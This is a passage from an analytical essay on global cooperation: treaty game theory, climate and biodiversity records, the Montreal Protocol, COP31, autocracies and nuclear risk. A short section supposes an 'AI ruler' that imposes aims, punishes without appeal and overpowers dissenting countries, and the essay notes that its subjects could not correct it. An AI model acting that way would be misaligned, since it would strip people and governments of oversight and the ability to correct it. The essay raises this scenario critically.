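A village can fine or banish a family that overuses a shared resource, but no one can cut a country off from the atmosphere. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state but can't force it to comply. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models such treaties and concludes that they can do little when many countries share a resource.

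A year later, Barrett (1995) worked through an example with ten identical countries in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. Each country's net benefit is 10*Q* − *q*²/8, where *q* is the country's own cut in pollution and *Q* is the total cut by all ten. Each country benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own, and every further unit it cuts costs more than the last.

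A country acting alone cuts 40 units, the point at which one more unit would cost it 10. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so two members cut 80 units each, three cut 120 each, and so on.

| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to a member | Net benefit to an outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
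| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have a treaty, an outsider gets 4,600. It would get the same amount if it became the third member, so Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth country's payoff would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the gains from full cooperation.

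A treaty of all ten would not last either. If one country left, the other nine would cut a little less in response. The leaver would lose 7,200 in benefits because the environment would be dirtier, but it would save 19,800 in costs. The other nine can't credibly threaten anything harsher, because deeper retaliation would hurt them too.

The figure of three depends on the formulas used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, a stable treaty can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them. But large treaties were stable only where the countries would have done nearly as much without one. In *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the report's last chapter, Barrett explained the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in this way. He cited an American government estimate that the benefits of the treaty's cuts to the United States would have exceeded their costs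 even if no other country had made them.

Barrett argues that countries can't sustain cooperation by threatening to end it forever if anyone cheats, as players did in the public goods game. Although countries deal with each other repeatedly, the threat isn't believable, because once somebody has cheated, everyone gains by forgiving and starting again, and the cheat knows this in advance. He simulated rich countries paying poor ones to protect wildlife, allowing only believable threats. Full cooperation could hold among as many as 71 countries in a case where it would gain almost nothing, but among only three in the case where it would gain the most.

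Finus and McGinty (2015) showed that differences between countries can make cooperation easier, particularly if those that gain most pay the others to take part, and can then reverse Barrett's pessimistic result. Large treaties can also last in models where a country's exit causes a long and costly delay before the next agreement. Barrett warned that his conclusions came from "rather special models". His conclusions are a good reason not to judge a treaty by its number of signatures, but they don't prove that large-scale cooperation is impossible.

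Ostrom argued that the world should not rely on one treaty. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that emissions come from countless decisions by households, firms, cities and regions, and that many ways of cutting them also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. A city can act for those benefits without waiting for the rest of the world, and others can copy what works. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues had similarly found no large American police force that did better overall than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, although sharing crime laboratories and radio services did help.

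The public goods game shows when this argument works. A player gets back 0.3 for each unit given. If giving also brought a private benefit of 0.8, such as cleaner air at home, each unit would return 1.1 and even a selfish player would give. Closing a coal plant in a crowded city probably brings local benefits that large. Capturing carbon dioxide from a remote cement works brings much smaller ones. Ostrom accepted that local action would not be enough without global agreement. Her approach reduces how much a treaty has to achieve, which is useful if treaties are as weak as Barrett thought.

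### What AI could add

The table gives examples of what an AI could do about each kind of failure at each degree of delegation.

| Failure | Tool | Adviser | Controller | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Estimates the fish stock | Recommends a quota | Adjusts the quota as data arrive | Sets the quota, even if its estimate is wrong |
| Missing technology | Designs a better battery | Recommends which designs to fund | Spends a research budget | Orders the factories |
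| Conflicting incentives | Makes the clean option cheaper | Proposes a deal that benefits everyone | Divides the burden within agreed limits | Imposes a division |
| Weak enforcement | Finds illegal boats in satellite images | Suggests where to send patrols | Issues fines under agreed rules | Punishes without appeal |
| Disagreement about aims | Shows what each choice would cost | Suggests compromises | Pursues the aims it is given | Chooses the aims |

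More intelligence is most directly useful where knowledge or technology is missing. A better model might have revealed the error about Newfoundland's cod years earlier, and a tool or an adviser could have provided that model without taking any power from the ministers.

Intelligence by itself helps less when people's incentives conflict. Each player in the public goods game earns the most by keeping the money, so keeping it is not a mistake, and an honest adviser would have to say so. An invention can help by changing the payoffs. If the organiser multiplied the pot by more than ten instead of three, every unit given would return more than one unit to the giver, and nobody would need persuading to give. Hassabis hopes cheap clean energy will do roughly this for the climate.

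Where no invention changes the payoffs enough, somebody needs the authority to bind the parties, and intelligence does not confer that authority. An AI controller has only the authority that countries give it. If ten countries let an AI set their emissions, they have in effect signed a treaty. A country that dislikes its share can leave, so Barrett's arithmetic applies again. The AI could avoid this problem only by overpowering the countries that wanted to leave. Force would then be holding the agreement together, and a less intelligent ruler with the same force could do it too.

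Enforcement also needs authority, though AI could make it easier. If satellites and software raised the chance of catching a defector from one in four to near certainty, a fine of just over 7 units would deter as well as one over 28 did before. Somebody would still have to board the boat and collect the fine. The evidence from villages also favours monitors who answer to the users. An AI controller could meet that condition if the users could change its rules or dismiss it, but an AI ruler could not. It can also be useful for an enforcer to make exceptions. When Hirano's headman chose the wrong day, a machine that applied the rules perfectly would have kept the thirty intruders off the mountain, and they might have lost their vegetables.

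Disagreement about aims is even harder to resolve, because the parties may already agree on every fact. An AI adviser might find a compromise on whaling that Norway and Australia had both missed. An AI controller couldn't start until the two countries had settled the aim, while an AI ruler would choose between them.

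## How well governments have managed the environment

Barrett's model predicts that countries will cooperate least where cooperation would achieve most. Governments have negotiated environmental treaties for half a century, so we can check this prediction against the results. The second premise holds only if governments' record is so bad that reform alone could not prevent collapse.

### Biodiversity and plastics

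In 2010, governments adopted the twenty Aichi biodiversity targets, most with a deadline of 2020. They included ending overfishing, at least halving the loss of forests and protecting 17 per cent of the land. The UN's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020) found that the world had fully met none of the targets and partly met six. Governments did relatively well on protected areas, since a government can create these without other countries' agreement, but made little progress on cutting subsidies that harm nature.

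The targets applied to the world as a whole, so no single country could break them, and there was no penalty for falling short. Conservation still had an effect, though far less than governments had promised. The same assessment estimated that without it, two to four times as many bird and mammal species would have died out over the decade.

Governments agreed in 2022 to write a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. They missed the deadline in Busan, South Korea, and another round of talks collapsed in Geneva in August 2025. About a hundred countries wanted to limit how much new plastic the world makes. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers of oil, the main raw material for plastic, wanted the treaty to focus on waste. Everyone at the talks knew that plastic was reaching the sea, so better knowledge would not have resolved the disagreement.

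### Emissions and pledges

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly Emissions Gap Report compares what countries are doing about the climate with what their goals require. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the October 2026 edition estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That was roughly 0.1 billion tonnes less than the year before, but the margin of error is too wide to show that emissions have peaked. Emissions from fossil fuels still rose slightly, and a quieter year for wildfires helped offset the increase, as Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) explains.

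On current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 and continue after that. If countries kept all their latest pledges and then made similar efforts, it would be 2.6°C. Meeting their additional net-zero targets would lower it to about 2.1°C.

UNEP no longer sees any way to avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. In its most ambitious pathway, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the emissions cuts this pathway would require with those countries have pledged, both measured from 2025.

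| Year | Cut needed | Cut pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

The pathway allows about 32 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035, while the pledges would result in 50 to 52 billion. Countries are not on course to meet even the pledges. The gap between pledges and actual policies seemed to shrink in 2026, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the pledge of the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that set the 1.5°C goal. American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* attributes the increase to a revival of coal and higher demand for electricity.

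### COP31 in Antalya

Countries negotiate over the climate at a yearly conference of the parties, or COP. The 31st, in Antalya, Turkey, was due to close on 20 November 2026. It ended almost 50 hours late, on 22 November, without its main document, the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls it the longest COP in history.

The final draft at COP31 accepted that warming would exceed 1.5°C. It set goals for electricity and for capturing carbon dioxide, but Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the draft did not explicitly mention the need to move away from fossil fuels. The EU, the UK, Panama, the Marshall Islands and several others rejected it. Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia had been the main opponents of explicitly mentioning a phase-out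 of fossil fuels.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the deal's collapse. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU then objected to the provisions on trade. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame an EU threat to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. The EU argued that consensus alone does not justify a weak text.

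The countries did agree on dozens of narrower matters. Daily Sabah counts 46 decisions under the three climate treaties, and Hürriyet gives the presidency's figure of 36 agenda items. Both can be right, because one item can lead to several decisions. Chatterjee and Kung count seven decisions on technology alone.

Most of the decisions were modest. One made UNEP the host of a centre that gives developing countries technical help. Another set out a programme of workshops and reports on climate finance but committed no new money, as Libnanews' *COP31* points out. Countries pledged about $50 million to a climate adaptation fund that aims to raise at least $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2029. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) cites an Indian think tank as saying that the talks on cutting emissions produced no decision because Saudi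 Arabia and Russia objected to the draft.

Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries backed a non-binding goal of raising electricity's share of the energy that people and firms use to 35 per cent by 2035. The share is now 23 per cent, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Klimaschutz* (2026). Deutschlandfunk also notes that Turkey's president announced the development of two new oilfields just as the conference began.

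Antalya supports the pessimists' case, but it does little to show that the world needs a more intelligent negotiator. Both sides had read the same science but wanted different things, and neither could make the other give way.

### How the ozone treaty worked

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because after each one it is free to react with more. Ozone shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above one of their Antarctic stations had fallen by roughly 40 per cent.

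Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened it repeatedly as the science and the substitutes improved, and rich countries stopped making almost all CFCs by 1996. The treaty had several features that the Paris Agreement lacks:

- Trade penalties. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, or buy products such as refrigerators that contained them, so staying out became costlier as more countries joined.
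- A fund. Rich countries pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching, and have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991.
- Extra time. Developing countries had about ten years longer to make the cuts.
- Voting. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the result binds every member. The majority must include most of the rich members and most of the poor ones.

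Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), by the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP, projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues simulated continued growth in CFC use and found that the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Governments averted this loss without AI, and it is the clearest case of them preventing a disaster in a planetary system.

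Barrett argued that the United States stood to gain from the cuts even if no other country made them. That helps explain why it led the negotiations. China and India had much less to gain and stayed out at first. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the treaty's members had agreed to set up the fund.

The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back.

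Some researchers think ozone depletion was simply an easy problem. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, calls a problem "benign" when the parties want the same thing and more "malign" the further apart their aims are. It cites a study that classes ozone depletion as benign for the European Community. Yet before 1987 the Community had resisted deep cuts, partly to protect its chemical firms. The problem looked much easier once the firms had substitutes to sell, which they developed partly because of the prospect of a treaty.

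### Acid rain and fisheries

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, mostly from burning coal, turns to acid in the air. From 1995 the United States limited the total that power plants could emit, issued permits up to that limit and let the plants trade them. Every large plant had to measure its emissions continuously. A plant that exceeded its permits paid a fine of $2,000 a ton, many times the price of a permit, and had to make up the excess the next year. Nearly all plants complied. Their sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1990, partly because of cheap low-sulphur coal and later natural gas.

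Europe's sulphur emissions also fell steeply, but it is less clear that a treaty was responsible. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, a group of mostly European countries promised to cut their emissions by 30 per cent, and the members made large cuts. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) found no sign that the protocol itself had made a difference, after allowing for the fact that countries already planning to cut were more likely to join.

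Fisheries have a mixed record that depends heavily on management. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) compiled estimates for fish stocks that scientists regularly assess. These stocks supply about half of the world's reported sea catch, and on average they were growing and had reached the levels managers aim for. In regions with little management, boats took about three times as large a share of the fish each year, and stocks were about half as abundant. Countries that assess their fish also tend to be rich and to enforce their rules, so the assessments don't explain all of the difference. The FAO still counts more than a third of the world's stocks as overfished, compared with a tenth in 1974.

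The High Seas Treaty took effect in January 2026, after about twenty years of discussion. It covers the waters beyond any country's control, nearly two-thirds of the ocean. Members can create protected areas there by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. The treaty is too new to have protected any marine life yet. Members can also opt out of a protected area if they object to it on certain grounds.

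### Solar power and the fall in projected warming

Projected warming has fallen since countries adopted the Paris Agreement, though by less than some officials claim. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, credits the agreement with lowering it from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. The 2.6°C figure assumes that countries keep all their pledges. UNEP puts the 2015 projections at 3 to 3.5°C, so the fall to today's 2.8°C under current policies is 0.2 to 0.7°C.

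Some of the year-to-year changes in projected warming come from recalculation. The 2025 Emissions Gap Report lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, but 0.1°C of that drop came from new methods (Mail & Guardian, *Off target*, 2025).

Cheap solar power accounts for part of the real improvement. From 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price to anyone who sold solar electricity to the grid. This created a market, and Chinese firms, with help from their own government, built factories to supply it. The price of panels fell by about 20 per cent each time the world's cumulative production doubled, so ten doublings would reduce it by 89 per cent. Solar supplied about 1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2015 and about 7 per cent in 2024.

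Governments began this change with subsidies decades ago, and it is the kind that Hassabis hopes AI will bring about. AI might help do the same for steel or jet fuel, but the history of solar shows that institutions can develop missing technology without AI, given time.

### Do treaties and policies work in general?

Successes or failures can be picked to suit an argument, so systematic studies are more useful. Hoffman and colleagues published the largest one on treaties, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, in 2022. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to the lead author's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and 82 of these gave enough detail to combine.

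The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team put the results on a common scale by dividing each estimated effect by its standard error. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The scale shows how confident we can be that a treaty had an effect, but not how large the effect was.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Environmental treaties had no measurable effect, although *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary from the team's own institute, Global Strategy Lab, adds that researchers may have studied some of them too little. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed likely to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The team appears to have planned that test in advance, since *International law’s effects on health and its social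 determinants*, a 2016 plan for a review of this kind, lists enforcement among the features to compare.

This fits the public goods game, in which a large enough fine removes the incentive to defect. Members of a trade treaty can punish a country that breaks the rules with tariffs, and the Montreal Protocol also had trade penalties, but a country that misses its climate pledge faces only criticism.

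The study doesn't prove that environmental treaties are useless, for two reasons. Researchers usually measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, which is impossible when every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol. Countries also choose whether to join, which distorts the comparison. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* (2022) reports that the UN's treaty on children's rights probably caused child labour to rise, but an unfair comparison is a likelier explanation.

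Domestic policies are easier to test because countries adopt them at different times. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Stechemesser and colleagues examined 1,500 policies from 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They used machine learning to look for sudden drops in a sector's emissions that similar countries did not share and that population, income and weather could not explain. They then checked which policies the country had introduced around that time.

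"Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions" found 63 large drops in emissions, averaging about 19 per cent. Most followed a combination of policies. In Britain, emissions from electricity fell sharply after the government set a minimum carbon price while subsidising renewables and planning to close coal plants. Bans and subsidies rarely produced a large drop by themselves, but taxes and carbon prices sometimes did.

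More than 63 of the 1,500 policies may have worked, because the method detects only abrupt changes. It would miss a policy like Germany's solar subsidy, whose main effect was to make panels cheaper worldwide over twenty years. Still, the 63 drops together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 1 to 3 per cent of one year's greenhouse gas emissions. Governments know how to cut emissions but have seldom done so on a large scale.

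### Autocracies and democracies

An AI ruler would be a kind of autocrat, so it matters whether human autocrats protect the environment better than democracies do. Lovelock suspected that they might, and told the Guardian in 2010 that dealing with climate change might require people to "put democracy on hold for a while". The argument is that an autocrat can ignore voters, who dislike paying now for benefits that come later.

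China is the usual example of a government that can protect the environment without having to win elections. It cut fine-particle air pollution by about 40 per cent in the decade after 2013 by closing old factories and replacing coal boilers, and in 2024 it installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity. But it also emits more carbon dioxide than the United States and the EU combined. Soviet planners, who also did not have to win elections, drained the Aral Sea.

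Studies comparing many countries offer little evidence that autocracies handle climate change better than democracies. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) compared 185 countries and found that democracies made stronger commitments on climate, though the effect on their emissions was unclear. *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (Povitkina, 2018) found that more democratic countries had lower emissions only where corruption was low. Where corruption was high, democracies and autocracies did about equally badly.

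Autocrats also find it hard to learn the truth from officials who want to please them. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone and colleagues found that reported particle levels rose by 35 per cent when China's government installed automatic air monitors in place of ones that local officials could tamper with. This suggests that officials had been hiding much of the pollution. An AI ruler with its own sensors might avoid this problem and so have better information than a human autocrat, but its subjects would have no more power to correct it.

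### Reforms that need no AI

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a remedy for free-riding. Members of a club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside it. In Barrett's example with ten countries, a country that abandons full cooperation is 12,600 better off, so a tariff that costs it more than that would make it stay.

In Nordhaus's model, which divides the world into 15 regions, no climate club lasts without a tariff. A tariff of a few per cent keeps nearly every region in if the carbon price is $25 a tonne, but at $100 a tonne even a 10 per cent tariff is too low to sustain a large club. Tariffs are a more believable threat than polluting more in revenge, because some industries in the member countries want them anyway. The model leaves out retaliation, though, and a trade war could cost the members more than they gain from the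 club.

The EU has begun a narrower version, a carbon price on imports of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods. Suppose making a tonne of steel abroad emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the charge applies in full, in 2034, the importer will owe €160. If the exporting country already charges its steelmakers €50 per tonne, €100 will go to its own treasury and the importer will owe only €60. This gives the governments of exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves.

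The charge covers only what a country sells to the EU, so it doesn't affect a coal plant that powers homes in India. The charge also causes resentment. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries at Antalya complained about the harm from trade measures like this one.

Majority voting is the most commonly suggested reform for the COPs. Most UN bodies can vote, but oil producers blocked the voting rule when the climate talks began in the 1990s, as Mother Jones' *One rule is dooming the UN climate talks* (2025) recounts. Countries have worked by consensus ever since, though one country's objection does not always block a decision. In 2010 the chair overrode an objection from Bolivia, as Superinteressante's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?* (2026) points out, but a chair could hardly do that to the EU or Saudi Arabia. Panama asked in Antalya for a path to simple majority voting.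 Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the talks, said that changing the consensus rule would itself require consensus.

Voting might not have helped at Antalya. Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31* reports that, according to the European Commission, more than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm earlier commitments, including the one on fossil fuels. But Chatterjee and Kung estimate that more than 100 developing countries opposed including a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels, and report that many were willing to adopt the pact as it stood. A vote could therefore have passed the weak text over the EU's objection. Even a strong text would not have forced Saudi Arabia to close any oil wells, because a country that loses a vote can ignore the result or leave.

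Majority voting works better when a country that loses a vote would be worse off leaving the agreement than accepting the result. Members of the Montreal Protocol can outvote one another, and a country that quit would face the trade penalties. A voting rule would therefore probably help the climate most if a climate club or a border charge already gave countries a reason to stay.

### Two readings of the same record

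A pessimist would say governments succeed only on easy problems. A handful of firms made most of the CFCs and could also sell the substitutes, while the sulphur that acidified American lakes came mostly from American power plants under a single government. Climate change and the loss of nature involve nearly everything people do, and emissions have risen by about 40 per cent over thirty years of talks. The best reforms, such as a climate club with real penalties, need agreement from the countries they would constrain. Time is also short, as UNEP estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

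An optimist would answer that governments made some of these problems easy to solve. Solar power cost far more than coal in 2000, and it became cheap because a few countries paid for it without waiting for a treaty. Total emissions are also a poor measure of what policy achieved, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been if governments had done nothing. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* quotes Mohamed Adow, director of the think tank Power Shift Africa, as saying after the latest UNEP report that "the technology is racing ahead while political leadership is dragging its feet". If he is right, the main shortage is political will, which more capable AI would not supply.

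The pessimist is right that governments have acted too slowly to keep warming below 1.5°C, and no reform can now change that. But the second premise is about collapse, and warming of 2.8°C is not known to cause civilisation to collapse. The premise also covers reformed institutions, and nobody has yet tried a climate treaty with penalties like those of the Montreal Protocol.

The pessimist's case is strongest for biodiversity. A power company can replace a coal plant with solar panels and sell the same electricity, but a rancher who clears Amazon forest wants the land itself, and no invention so far gives him a cheaper way to get it. Brazil nevertheless cut the yearly loss of its Amazon forest by about 80 per cent between 2004 and 2012, using satellite alerts, police raids, new reserves and limits on credit for farmers who broke the law. Clearing rose when later governments enforced the rules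 less strictly, and fell after 2022, when a new government tightened enforcement.

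## Nuclear weapons under human and machine control

Brazil had time to correct its forest policy, but a nuclear failure would be harder to correct because a single one could kill hundreds of millions of people within days and damage farming worldwide for years. Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest example for the view that human management is too dangerous to continue, but they are also where a mistake by an AI would be hardest to undo.

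### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the chance of nuclear war in any year is *p*, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. This is about 63 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and 9.5 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a danger that builds up for as long as a situation lasts a "state risk". The formula is too simple because it treats every year alike, when the risk was clearly far higher in October 1962 than in October 1992.

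Nobody knows what *p* is. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who attended the same meetings, later thought the risk might have been as large as one in 100.

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war also differ. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, and also forecasters with strong track records, how likely a nuclear conflict was to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median forecaster 1 per cent. These equal roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year, or 22 and 5 per cent over a century. Most such wars would leave many survivors, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next hundred years at only about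 one in 1,000.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 provides only limited evidence about the annual risk. If that risk were 1 per cent, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through the past 81 years without a nuclear war. At 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 92 per cent, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. It is stronger evidence against very high estimates, since at 4 per cent a year the chance would have been less than one in 25.

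### Three near misses

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were low, and it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it. Other veterans dispute parts of the story.

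On 9 November 1979, computers at the American and Canadian air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert and fighters took off. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. Data for a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that an American missile was on its way, and then four more. Tensions between the Soviet Union and the United States were already high because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a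 false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov may have saved the world, as people sometimes say, but no one can show that he did. His superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, and they might have waited for the radars too. In 1979 and 1983 machines raised false alarms and people recognised the mistakes, but on the submarine the danger came from an exhausted captain.

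### Soot, harvests and famine

A nuclear war could also cause ecological collapse, and far faster than warming could. Soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight and heat the air around it. The warm air can lift the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it could block sunlight for years, cooling the ground and shortening the growing season.

In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (2022), Xia and colleagues put different amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather to estimate harvests and fish catches. Three of their cases were:

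| War | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small weapons | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every case, most of the victims would starve, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Farmers would surely adapt somewhat, but they might also lack fuel and fertiliser, and the model doesn't include those shortages.

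The biggest dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 small weapons. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, so there would be no nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and Bardeen, who are among the main proponents of the nuclear winter theory, replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with little to burn and stopped the fire simulation too early. In 2020 a team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the amount of soot reaching the stratosphere depends on how much fuel a city contains. Sparse fuel produced little lasting smoke, but dense fuel put enough into the stratosphere to cool the world for several years.

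Real fires provide evidence for both sides. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low and had little effect on the global climate, although some scientists had feared a larger one. Smoke from Australia's bushfires in 2019 and 2020 rose far into the stratosphere. The estimate of 5 billion deaths is therefore highly uncertain, but even 500 million would be the worst famine in history.

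### Arms control in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), the two countries now have no binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although both sides said they were keeping to the limits.

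Russia offered to observe the limits for another year. President Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and Russia says a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

In February, the US and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021, and their negotiators agreed that new talks should start quickly, according to *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (Africanews, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. At the end of September, after those six months had passed, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday",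 according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first time all three had met together. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a joint American and Soviet statement from 1985, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

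The wider Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is also under strain. Its members review it about every five years, and in both 2015 and 2022 they failed to agree on a final document. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the text because it objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

As at the climate talks in Antalya, the governments understand one another well enough but want different things. An AI adviser might suggest different limits for countries with different arsenals, but each government would still have to prefer those limits to building more weapons.

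### Skill or luck

Some evidence suggests that people are coping with nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since August 1945. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of more than 80 per cent.

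| Country | All warheads | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 | 1,718 |
| United States | 5,177 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 24 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 180 | – |
| Pakistan | 170 | – |
| Israel | 90 | – |
| North Korea | 50 | – |

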